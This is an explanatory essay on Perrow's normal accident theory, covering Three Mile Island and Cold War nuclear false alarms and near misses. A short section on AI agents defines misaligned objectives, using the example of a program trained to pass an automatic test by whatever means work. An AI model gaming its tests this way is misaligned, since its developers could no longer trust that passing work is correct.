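# Normal-accident theory applied to AI in military and nuclear systems

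## Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Normal accident theory is an attempt, from the sociology of organizations, to explain why some technologies have serious accidents even when competent people run them carefully. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set it out in full in the 1984 book *Normal Accidents: Living with High-Risk Technologies*. Perrow argued that when the parts of a system can affect one another in many unplanned ways, small failures will eventually combine into something nobody anticipated. If the system also runs fast and has no slack, its operators will not work out what is happening in time to stop it. Perrow began with a nuclear power station but also applied the theory to nuclear weapons and military early warning, and analysts have since applied it to weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*,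 used it to argue that militaries can reduce the risk of accidents with such weapons but can never eliminate it.

Perrow had no background in industrial safety when a US government commission asked him to take part in its investigation of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, people at the time routinely blamed accidents on faulty machines or operators' lapses, neither of which fell within sociology. Perrow first stated a different view two years later, and nearly everything in his theory derives from a few hours of events at the plant.

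### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

The reactor had two loops of water. The primary loop ran through the core under high pressure and carried heat to the steam generators, where it boiled the water in the secondary loop. The steam drove the turbine. The pressurizer, a tank on the primary loop, held water beneath a cushion of steam that kept the pressure steady. A relief valve sat on top of the tank. Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* reprints the presidential commission's account, which times events to the second.

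The trouble started in the secondary loop, where a crew was clearing clogged resin from a polisher, a machine that purifies the water. A faulty valve had let water (perhaps a cupful, according to Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow's book) leak into the air line that operates the polishers' valves. Those valves probably snapped shut, and at 4:00:36 a.m. the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. Two seconds later the turbine shut down automatically, as designed.

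With no water reaching the steam generators, the primary loop could not shed its heat. Its water expanded, the pressure rose and the relief valve opened, again as it should have. Eight seconds into the accident, the control rods dropped into the core and stopped fission. The core still needed cooling, because radioactive material left over from fission keeps giving off heat, at about 6 percent of the rate during normal operation.

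Emergency pumps had started to feed the steam generators, and at 14 seconds an operator noticed that they were running. He did not notice that a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines was blocking the water. Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag hung over one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other.

Meanwhile the pressure had dropped far enough that the relief valve should have closed at 13 seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the panel showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. But the light was wired to the command and didn't measure the valve's actual position. Cooling water drained out of the reactor for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

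The operators' training then led them to make matters worse. Two minutes into the accident, high-pressure injection pumps came on automatically and began pouring about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the primary loop. No instrument measured the water level in the core, so the crew judged it from the level in the pressurizer, which was rising. Their instructors had taught them never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its steam cushion the pressure becomes hard to control. So the operator Edward Frederick shut off one injection pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. By five and a half minutes, the water around the core was turning to steam, which was pushing water up into the pressurizer. The pressurizer level was rising because the core was losing water, but the operators thought it meant the reactor was too full and started draining it further.

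About a hundred alarms sounded within minutes. Craig Faust, the other operator at the panel, later told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. George Kunder, a senior technical manager who arrived at 4:45, had never seen the pressurizer level so high with the pressure so low. At 6:22 somebody shut a backup valve and stopped the leak. The commission could not determine whose idea this was, and Frederick testified at one point that the crew could not think of anything else to try. More than a third of the coolant had escaped in the first 100 minutes, and over half the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* ranks it as the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear power history, though the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable health effects.

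### Which links could the operators have foreseen?

Perrow counted four failures: the loss of the feedwater pumps, the shut emergency valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. None was unusual on its own. Water had leaked into the polishers' controls at least twice before. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) records that the relief valve had failed at least eleven times at other plants and once before in this unit. After that earlier failure, the plant installed the indicator light, choosing a cheaper kind that showed the signal sent to the valve. Operators testified that in a plant with one or two thousand valves, you expect to find one or two in the wrong position now and then. The commission concluded that the eight minutes without emergency feedwater mostly added to the confusion and had no significant effect on the outcome.

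There were other clues. The pipe below the relief valve was hot, and under one of the plant's procedures a temperature of 200 degrees Fahrenheit indicated an open valve. But the valve had been leaking for weeks, so the pipe always ran hot, and the shift supervisor attributed the reading to leftover heat. The crew kept accepting an ordinary explanation for each sign.

The operators could not have understood how the failures combined. In every situation they had trained for, a rising pressurizer level meant plenty of water, and their training covered only accidents with one main cause. The commission held that falling pressure together with a steady coolant temperature should still have alerted them to a leak. Consultants to the regulator disagreed and traced the human errors to the equipment, the way it presented information, and the procedures and training. Understanding Society's *High reliability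 organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's conclusion from his book: "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

Other people had foreseen the combination, which is a harder problem for Perrow. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there cut back the same pumps for the same reason. That reactor was running at about 9 percent of capacity and was not damaged. Michelson, an engineer at another utility, described the whole sequence in a memo that reached the regulator in November 1977 and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, the following April. Engineers at the manufacturer wanted to warn every plant, but the company did not act on their memo for months because colleagues feared that the advice would cause pressurizers to overfill.

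Perrow tells this story himself and answers that such warnings stand out only afterwards. Plants were sending the regulator some 2,000 event reports a year, and he argues that nobody could have said in advance which one mattered. He adds that the corrected instructions turned out to be dangerous when another plant followed them some months later, and that they were then changed back to something close to the old ones. This is a decent answer, but it requires "unanticipated" to mean unanticipated by the people who needed to know, and a failure to pass on knowledge looks easier to fix than a limit on what anyone could know. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, reopened the question for the case that gave rise to the theory.

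### Two kinds of accident

Perrow classified failures by how far the damage spreads. A plant consists of parts (a valve), units made up of parts (a steam generator), subsystems made up of units (the secondary cooling loop) and the system as a whole. He called damage that stays within a part or a unit an incident, and damage that reaches a subsystem or the whole system an accident. He divided accidents into two kinds.

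In a **component failure accident**, one or more parts fail in a sequence that the designers anticipated. For example, a pump breaks and the equipment that depends on it stops, a case covered in the manual. A **system accident**, Perrow's other name for a normal accident, is "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". The two differ in whether anybody foresaw how the failures would connect, not in the number of failures or the size of the damage.

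System accidents are a small minority of accidents. According to Ohio University, Perrow estimated that a tenth of the roughly 3,000 events reported each year in the American nuclear industry were accidents, and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year. Most of these were harmless to the public.

The two kinds of accident can be hard to tell apart. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, a piece of zirconium sheet tore loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. The builders had added the sheet late, as a safety device, and it did not appear on the blueprints. Perrow still classed this as a component failure accident, presumably because any reactor designer expects blocked coolant to melt fuel, even if nobody expected that particular obstruction. Another analyst could have read the definition correctly and still called it a system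 accident.

### Complexity and coupling

Two properties make a system prone to system accidents. The first, **interactive complexity**, is the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible ways. Perrow listed its usual sources: parts that are close together but belong to different steps of the process, components that serve two purposes, unintended feedback loops, instruments that measure indirectly, and processes that nobody fully understands. For example, a heat exchanger can save fuel by using waste heat from one stage of a chemical plant to warm another. When it breaks, it disrupts both stages, and the operators see the symptoms of both mixed together.

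Connections like that can also cause **common-mode failure**, in which one cause disables several safeguards thought to be independent. At the Rancho Seco plant in California in 1978, an operator dropped a light bulb while changing it in a control panel. The bulb short-circuited a group of sensors and controls, the reactor shut itself down, and the operators could not tell what condition it was in.

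Planning for every failure in a complex system is difficult partly because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Among *n* parts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 parts make 45 pairs and 100 parts make 4,950. If three failures have to coincide, the number of possible combinations rises from 120 to 161,700, more than any team can examine and rehearse. These illustrative counts overstate the danger, because most pairs of parts never affect each other, and designers work hard to keep it that way. An assembly line with 100 stations also has 4,950 pairs, but a breakdown at one station only holds up the next. Perrow calls such systems linear. Even dangerous systems are mostly linear. By his rough estimate, 90 percent of the interactions in the more worrying systems might be linear, compared with 99 percent in others.

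The second property, **tight coupling**, is the absence of slack between parts, meaning the spare time, spare resources or freedom of action that lets people absorb a failure. Without slack, a change in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. In a tightly coupled process, the steps cannot be delayed or reordered, and only one method produces the result. Any backups must already be in place, because nobody will have time to improvise one. The Babcock and Wilcox design at Three Mile Island was an extreme case. Its steam generators could boil dry within two or three minutes of losing their water, and in the accident they took less than two. Competing designs took 15 or 30 minutes. The manufacturer had given up this slack for a reactor that could keep running when the turbine stopped.

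In 1981, Perrow still treated interaction and coupling as one idea, writing of parts that are "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'". By 1984, he had made them two independent axes of a grid.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Post office | University |

Perrow explains the cells in his 2001 encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*. When part of a dam fails, everyone understands what has happened, but nobody can isolate the failure, and the rest of the dam may fail too. A university is full of unexpected interactions and even values them, but it has slack everywhere, so another teacher can take a class and a dean can retract a bad decision the next week. A failure at the post office is easy to understand and easy to work around. The nuclear plant's cell is the only one where failures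 both baffle people and spread faster than they can respond. Perrow also put military early warning and nuclear weapons accidents in that cell.

The engineer Nancy Leveson and three co-authors attacked the grid on the evidence. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), pointed out that commercial aircraft sit in the dangerous cell and have a remarkably low accident rate, while mining sits well away from it and has always killed people. Part of this misses. Perrow's chart ranks exposure to *system* accidents, and he says himself that what kills miners is mostly preventable component failure. Their other complaint is stronger. Perrow placed whole industries on the chart, although coupling and complexity belong to particular designs, and engineers choose them. Air traffic control is safe, on their account, because people deliberately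 built it loose, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft. If that is right, a position on the grid describes how somebody built a thing, and somebody could build it differently. Perrow half agrees, since he too describes air traffic control as a system that grew looser over time. (He also conceded that he might have inferred some of the placements from the accident record, which would make the scheme circular.)

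### The dilemma of authority

Suppose a system does sit in the bad corner. Who should have the power to act when something goes wrong?

Tightly coupled systems need centralized control because events move fast, steps must happen in a fixed order, and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole system. An operator who improvises in one part may damage another. Complex systems need decentralized control because the first signs of an unexpected interaction are small and local, and the operators closest to the equipment are the most likely to understand them, provided they are free to act without asking. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organization to be centralized and decentralized at the same time.

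A small episode at Three Mile Island illustrates this. A little after 4:20, someone in the auxiliary building telephoned the control room to report an instrument showing more than six feet of water in the basement sump of the reactor's containment building. The water had come from the open relief valve. The caller could not monitor the reactor, and the control room operators, who could, did not know where the water was coming from. Frederick recommended switching off the sump pumps, which was sensible because the water might be radioactive. The valve kept leaking for another two hours.

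In practice, Perrow found, risky systems tended to err toward centralized control, partly because designers and managers like to keep power at the center. He granted that immediate, centralized responses also had advantages. The only solution he saw was to redesign the system to be simpler or slower, which costs money. He described Canadian reactors as reportedly more forgiving than American ones and far less efficient. He therefore concluded that society should give up some technologies altogether.

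Researchers in the rival school, **high reliability theory**, think Perrow was too pessimistic. They hold that some organizations can run hazardous technology almost without accidents through culture, training and learning, and they emphasize the role of front-line workers who know the equipment well enough to depart from a foolish rule. Their examples include aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Leveson and colleagues object that these have more slack than they appear to, since a carrier in peacetime can usually delay or divert an incoming aircraft. If so, the examples do not test Perrow's dilemma where it is most severe.

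### What "inevitable" means

Perrow called these accidents normal and inevitable because the possibility of them is built into the system, not because they are frequent, as people often think he meant. He compared them to death: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

A second calculation, also purely an illustration, shows how a failure that is very unlikely in any one operation can become close to certain in the long run. Suppose a failure has a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in each operation, the operations are independent, and the odds never change. The chance of getting through 100,000 operations without it is (1 − 1/100,000) raised to the power of 100,000, or about 37 percent, so there is about a 63 percent chance that it happens at least once. That chance is roughly 10 percent after 10,000 operations and 95 percent after 300,000, though it never quite reaches 100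 percent. The calculation doesn't predict when the failure will happen, because it assumes that every operation carries the same risk.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the odds never change. If people instead learn, and the risk per operation halves after every 100,000 operations, the expected number of failures is 1 in the first stretch, a half in the next and a quarter after that, and the total never exceeds 2, however long the system runs. The chance of ever having the failure then levels off at about 86 percent, or lower if people learn faster. The claim that failure is inevitable therefore depends on learning as much as on complexity, because it holds only if repairs and training fail to reduce the risk fast enough. The arithmetic alone does not show that they will fail, but Perrow had reasons for thinking so. System accidents seldom repeat themselves, so fixing the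 last one does little to prevent the next, and every added safety device is one more part that can interact with the others.

Perrow was never very definite about how often normal accidents occur. In 1981 he described them as infrequent but far from rare, and expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear plants over the following five years. In the 2001 article he called them quite rare, since everything has to come together in just the right way. Catastrophes are rarer still. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people at Bhopal in India in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None of them was, because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses happened to be favorable.

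Perrow also defined system accidents strictly. Bhopal, the Chernobyl reactor explosion, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill all came after his book and made it famous, but he judged that none of them was truly a system accident, because in each he saw large and avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers. His strictness leaves the theory with few big disasters as examples and makes it hard to test by waiting for more. Three Mile Island is still the worst American nuclear power accident more than forty years later, which is evidence against a gloomy reading of the 1981 article. But the theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, so a long period without one can't refute it. It is still useful for examining a particular system, by asking where unplanned interactions could arise and how long people would have to notice them.

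### AI agents and misaligned objectives

Scharre defines an autonomous system as one that performs a task by itself once someone has switched it on. Toasters, thermostats and aircraft autopilots all qualify. An **AI agent** is a more capable system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. An agent asked to book a trip might search for flights, compare them, fill in the forms and pay. A **misaligned objective** is a goal that an AI system in effect pursues and that differs from what its developers or operators want. The definition depends on what the system's behavior consistently brings about, whether or not the system wants anything. For example, developers may want a program to write correct software, but training may have shaped it to pass an automatic test by whatever means work. That program has a misaligned objective even if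 none of its parts is faulty.

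## Nuclear weapons before AI

Perrow put military early warning and nuclear weapons accidents in the worst cell of his grid. The American political scientist Scott Sagan spent several years studying formerly secret US records to test that placement, and published the results in 1993 as *The Limits of Safety*. He examined whether normal accident theory or high reliability theory better described how the United States handled its nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

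Sagan picked American nuclear forces because they seemed the case most likely to support the optimists. Everyone from the president down had a reason to prevent an accident that might kill millions. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and land-based missiles, had plenty of money, strict discipline and intensive training. If good management can make a hazardous technology safe, it should have done so there. Sagan also concluded, in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2003), that whatever problems arose in a professional military under strong civilian control would probably be worse in other nuclear states.

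### Where the two theories disagree

High reliability theory came out of the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, names Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karl Weick as the other early researchers. They looked for what was common to organizations that did dangerous work but rarely had disasters. They did not assume that people are perfectly rational. According to Sagan's summary, quoted in Understanding Society, they believed that a well-designed organization can make up for its members' weaknesses.

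| | High reliability theorists expect | Normal accident theorists expect |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaders' priorities** | Leaders put safety first and the organization follows | Safety competes with output, budgets and careers |
| **Redundancy** | Backups make a reliable whole out of unreliable parts | Backups add hidden interactions and encourage risk-taking |
| **Decentralized authority** | People close to a problem deal with it quickly, guided by a shared culture | Tight coupling demands central control, and a strong culture breeds cover-ups |
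| **Learning** | People learn from accidents, near misses and simulations | Fear of blame hides near misses and distorts the lessons |

How far leaders can put safety first depends on what the organization is for. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that air traffic control exists largely to keep aircraft safe, so its leaders can easily put safety first. Strategic Air Command (SAC) also had to be ready for war. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan as writing that political leaders wanted forces that would always work, even after a devastating Soviet first strike, and would never have a serious accident. These demands conflict because a weapon that crews can launch quickly is usually easier to launch by mistake.

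Decentralized authority raises a similar difficulty. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this works because calling off a landing is almost always safe, so the sailor doesn't need to know what is happening elsewhere. Officers watching for a nuclear attack have no option that is almost always safe. Dismissing a warning is safe if the warning is false, but if the attack is real, their country may lose the bombers and missiles it was counting on to retaliate.

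Sagan named three ways redundancy can backfire: one cause can disable all the backups (common-mode error), people can slack off because they assume somebody else is checking, and people can take bigger risks because they feel protected. The third contributed to the loss of *Challenger*. According to Leveson and colleagues, managers were willing to launch the shuttle in cold weather partly because its booster joints had a second rubber seal. The second seal failed along with the first. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a site that keeps adding guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error.

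Sagan thinks blame makes it harder for organizations to learn from accidents. Senior people have an incentive to blame operators, since this clears them of responsibility and firing an operator is easier than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they keep quiet about near misses.

The optimists' evidence was weaker than it looked. Roberts had proposed calling an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac and colleagues reply that nearly any organization still in business would meet that standard, because most hazardous work could go wrong at any second. La Porte and a co-author had also written that the people they studied knew almost everything technical about what they were doing, whereas Perrow's theory is about systems that nobody knows that well.

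### Errors during the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and American forces went on alert. Sagan found a string of errors from the following days. Senior officials never heard about some of them and did not recognize how serious others were.

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at the air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off sabotage alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so the horn that signaled a Soviet attack went off instead. Pilots who had never flown with a nuclear weapon on board started the engines of nuclear-armed interceptors. A commander telephoned Duluth, learned that there was no attack and sped onto the runway with lights flashing to stop them. Racket's *The Duluth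 Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021) retells the story with Sagan's help. Sagan calls it the most bizarre close call in the archives, but adds that many steps still separated those planes from all-out war.

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile was about to hit Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), the station was running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon and confused the operators. Overlapping radars that should have checked the sighting were not operating. The office that normally told the operators about passing satellites was busy with other work because of the crisis. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which ran the warning system, learned that the report was false only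 when 9:02 passed and nothing exploded.

Of the Cuban incidents, this one comes closest to Perrow's strict definition of a system accident. The test tape, the satellite, the idle radar and the reassigned office were each ordinary on their own, and nobody had considered what would happen if they coincided.

In another case, nothing failed. SAC put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, then fired the tenth across the Pacific in a test scheduled before the crisis. Nobody considered how the launch might look to Soviet intelligence if it had learned that the other nine were armed. Nobody canceled the routine flights that sampled the air for traces of Soviet nuclear tests either, and one plane strayed over Siberia and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it.

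Perrow defined a system accident as an interaction of *failures*, which leaves out cases like Vandenberg. Leveson and colleagues consider this a serious gap. Their example is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed even though every part worked. Its legs produced a normal burst of electrical noise as they unfolded during the descent. The software treated the noise as a sign of touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early.

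At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately on their own, a serious breach of the safety rules. When investigators came after the Cuban missile crisis, somebody altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out. Complexity and coupling do not explain the cover-up, so Sagan had to extend Perrow's theory to account for it.

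### The bomber over Thule

By the late 1950s the Soviet Union was building missiles that could reach the United States in about half an hour. The Americans built a chain of radars to detect them, including one at Thule in Greenland, and planned to get their bombers into the air as soon as a warning came. But if Strategic Air Command lost contact with Thule, it would not know whether Soviet missiles had destroyed the radar or a communications line had failed.

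NORAD installed sensors at the Thule base that would report a nuclear explosion by radio. SAC wanted to be completely sure whether the base had been attacked, and it also wanted a source of warning under its own control, so it kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead whose crew could see the base.

At first, the extra check provided by a bomber over Thule worked. On 24 November 1961, SAC lost contact with the Thule radar station, called NORAD to find out why, and found that line dead too. Two simultaneous breakdowns seemed so unlikely that SAC ordered its whole alert force to prepare for takeoff. It called off the alert after the bomber got through to the station. The Union of Concerned Scientists attributes this common-mode failure to a single AT&T switch in Colorado. AT&T had assured the government that it had provided redundant circuits, but it had not.

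The US Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept an airborne alert force of bombers flying around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy every bomber on the ground. The bomber over Thule, Greenland, belonged to this force and therefore carried hydrogen bombs. In January 1968, a B-52 with four of them on board crashed near Thule and contaminated the area with plutonium, but none of the bombs produced a nuclear explosion.

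If one of the bombs had exploded close to the base, the blast would have destroyed the radar and cut off its signal. The bomb sensors would have correctly reported a nuclear explosion, and SAC would have called the plane and got no answer. SAC would then have had three apparently independent signs of a Soviet attack, all caused by one crash. According to Sagan, nobody at the Pentagon or SAC headquarters had imagined that the plane might crash and set off a bomb.

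The plane made a broken telephone line less dangerous, but it also created a new way to get a false warning, one that would have been harder to dismiss. This is the strongest example in Sagan's book of a safeguard backfiring, though the dangerous part of the chain never happened and nobody can say how SAC would have responded. The danger came from using one plane both to watch the base and to carry weapons. An unarmed aircraft could have watched the base just as well, and someone who noticed the problem could have separated the two jobs.

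Civilian officials ended the airborne alert the day after the crash. SAC went on planning to fly armed B-52s over Thule in future crises.

### False warnings in 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet attack and passed the warning to other command posts. In the next six minutes, fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada, missile crews went on the highest alert, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Somebody had loaded a training tape into a computer connected to the live warning system, so the attack on the screens looked just like the one the officers had trained for. But the satellites and radars showed no missiles, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that relations with Moscow were calm enough that people were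 skeptical from the start.

This was the second time a simulated attack had been mistaken for a real one. The first, the Tampa incident seventeen years earlier, happened at a different site and on different equipment. Perrow thought that system accidents seldom repeat, so a near repeat is better evidence of slow learning than of unforeseeable interactions.

*Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) describes a false warning that began at 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a display at SAC headquarters in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and a display at the Pentagon began to show submarine-launched ones. About 100 B-52 crews received orders to start their engines, and a command plane took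 off in Hawaii. The senior duty officers at the three command posts conferred and canceled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds. They doubted the warning because NORAD saw nothing, the missile numbers on the displays followed no logical pattern, and each post was getting different information.

NORAD left the equipment as it was, hoping the error would come back so engineers could trace it. It came back on 6 June. A White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that some bomber crews started their engines again. The engineers found a faulty 46-cent chip in a computer that sent NORAD's warnings to the other command posts. To test the lines, this computer constantly sent filler messages in the same format as a real warning, with a zero in the field for the number of missiles. The faulty chip put random digits in that field, and the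 system had none of the standard checks for errors.

An engineer who had looked closely at the message format could have foreseen this, so it is a poor example of an unforeseeable failure. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, blamed management. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) described an upgrade program that had started in 1968 and was still unfinished, and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job. GAO also reported that the Air Force had accepted a system with known deficiencies in September 1979, two months before the training tape. This fits a rival explanation that the political scientist Jeffrey Ding later developed, which traces military accidents to the way armed forces buy and build software. In 1985 GAO told Congress that the false events had not stopped, despite repairs.

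Borning did not think the United States had come anywhere near launching its missiles. The officers had time to notice that a computer was malfunctioning, and NORAD's procedures required confirmation from an independent set of sensors. Bracken, in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, agreed that in peacetime these safeguards would almost always stop a single error. He noted that American commands had dealt safely with about 1,500 false alarms between 1979 and 1982.

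Bracken worried about several errors happening at once during a crisis. On the night of 5 November 1956, while Britain and France were attacking Egypt and Soviet troops were putting down a revolt in Hungary, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. A senior American general reportedly feared that this would set off NATO's war plan, which then meant an all-out nuclear strike. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on an exercise. Because the reports arrived together, they looked like parts of one plan.

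A crisis also tightens the coupling. Going on alert removes some of the checks that stop errors in peacetime, and each side's sensors pick up the other's preparations. Bracken and Borning therefore treated the American and Soviet forces as a single system in which one side's precautions could set off the other's. According to Borning, neither country had ever been able to test its command system with both sides on high alert.

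### What people wanted

Perrow's argument is mainly about what people can understand in the time they have. Sagan added that the groups within a large organization have different aims. Some leaders may care most about safety, but others care more about output, the size of their own unit or their next promotion. The officers at Malmstrom wanted to be able to fire their missiles. SAC put a bomber over Thule partly because it did not want to depend on NORAD's sensors, so rivalry between the two commands helped create the redundancy that could have misled both.

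These interests also affect what an organization learns. At Malmstrom, somebody falsified the record. According to Borning, the Pentagon said it would not have disclosed the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 if the press had not already learned of them. Even when nobody hides a near miss, people can treat it as proof that the safeguards work because somebody caught the error. Sagan found that the military had not changed the relevant procedures after Vandenberg, Malmstrom or Tampa, and that it repeated the same hazardous operations when American forces went on alert during the October 1973 Arab-Israeli war.

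This evidence fills a gap in Perrow's case. Accidents are inevitable in the long run only if people fail to reduce the odds fast enough, and Sagan gave a reason they might fail even with many warnings to learn from. In a review that Princeton University Press quotes, Perrow wrote that Sagan had brought the theory "much closer to maturity."

But rivalry and concealment can cause accidents in simple, slow organizations too, so the parts of the record that Sagan explains by them are weaker evidence for Perrow's specific claim about complexity and coupling. They also suggest a different remedy, pressure from outsiders, which sometimes did force changes. In the 1950s, SAC's crisis plans sent its bombers to overseas bases that a surprise Soviet attack could easily have destroyed. Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation pointed this out, but SAC resisted, partly because it feared outside interference.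 The plans changed only after the analysts bypassed SAC and briefed the leaders of the Air Force.

Sagan concluded that the military had handled nuclear weapons less safely than people realized at the time, but "with more success than we should have reasonably expected." He blamed the problems on inherent limits to what any organization can do, not on incompetence at Strategic Air Command.

### Stanislav Petrov, 26 September 1983

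After the American false warnings, the Secretary of Defense advised President Carter to be prepared for another one but said that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis, according to documents published in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The best-known example of a human safeguard during the Cold War was on the Soviet side.

Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty at a Soviet early warning center when a satellite reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Earlier that month the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, killing almost 300 people, and relations between the two countries were very bad. Petrov had only minutes to decide. The satellite passed its checks, so under the procedures he should have reported an attack. He told his commanders that it was a false alarm, partly on instinct and partly because he doubted that the United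 States would start a war with only five missiles. He turned out to be right. Sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds had triggered the warning.

The Petrov incident shows that a warning system can report a nuclear attack while all of its equipment is working, and that on this occasion the procedures would have passed the error up the chain. There is no proof that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The Union of Concerned Scientists says in one place that following procedure would have meant recommending a launch, and in another that it would have meant reporting an attack, which are very different actions. Petrov could not launch anything himself. His superiors would have had to believe the report, and the country's leaders would have had to act on it before ground radars failed to find any missiles. Perhaps they would have, given how tense that autumn was, but there is no way to know. The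 story also depends heavily on Petrov's own memories, which *The Washington Post* published in 1999.

Supporters of either theory can cite the Petrov incident. A high reliability theorist would see an experienced person on the front line who knew when to ignore a rule. A normal accident theorist would reply that a different officer might have been on duty. Leveson and colleagues give reason to be cautious about the first reading, because operators who depart from procedure sometimes prevent accidents but frequently cause them, and usually only hindsight shows which. It also helped that the false warning showed only five missiles, which made it implausible. If the clouds had produced a hundred, Petrov's reasoning would have supported believing the warning.

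### Luck or robustness?

Leveson and colleagues looked at the same history and asked where the accidents were. Perrow had put nuclear weapons in the worst cell, yet in more than 60 years no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident. (Leveson was not defending every use of technology in this field, and argued in 2019 against using AI in nuclear command.)

Some critics thought the problem with normal-accident theory lay in Perrow's categories. He defined complexity and coupling loosely and relied on lists of examples, whereas engineers distinguish coupling through timing, control, data and physical structure. During the false warnings of June 1980, the command posts were tightly coupled through data, so one bad chip could lead crews to start bomber engines within minutes. The decision to launch was much more loosely coupled to that data, because people had to confer first and look for confirmation.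 This difference probably explains why the alarm spread so far and then stopped, but a single label for "early warning" hides it.

The vagueness also makes the theory hard to refute. Perrow conceded in a footnote that accident records helped decide where systems sit on the grid. A defender could therefore respond to another century of nuclear safety by moving nuclear weapons to a cell where the theory predicts fewer accidents. Perrow proposed testing the scheme on systems outside the book, with more rigorous definitions.

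Accidental detonation is a demanding test, though. Perrow counted any failure that damages a subsystem as an accident, and by that standard there have been many. Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear weapons, cites a document listing at least 1,200 weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, including 32 serious accidents. Blair gives safety engineers and the people who handled the weapons much of the credit for the absence of a full-scale explosion, but is still surprised that there wasn't one. The figures do not show how many of the 32 were *system* accidents, however. The crash of a plane carrying a hydrogen bomb, for example, can be an ordinary component failure.

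One of the worst nuclear near misses happened on 24 January 1961, when a B-52 lost a wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell to the ground. On one of them, five of the six safety devices failed. The sixth worked as designed, and it was all that prevented a nuclear explosion on American soil. If each device had an independent 1-in-100 chance of failing, the chance of exactly five failing would have been about 6 in 10 billion. It is much more likely that the crash caused several to fail at once. A near miss can reveal this kind of common-mode failure, but it cannot show how often the last safeguard would hold.

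The absence of accidental nuclear detonations does not settle the question either. If the chance of one were 1 in 1,000 each year, the probability of getting through 80 years without one would be about 92 percent. If the annual risk were ten times higher, the probability would still be about 45 percent, so the clean record favors the lower figure by only about two to one. Even an annual risk of 3.7 percent would leave a 1-in-20 chance of no detonation. These figures assume a constant risk, which is unrealistic, since the United States stopped flying bombers on airborne alert in 1968. The absence of accidental nuclear war has a further problem as evidence, because historians can only study a history that they survived.

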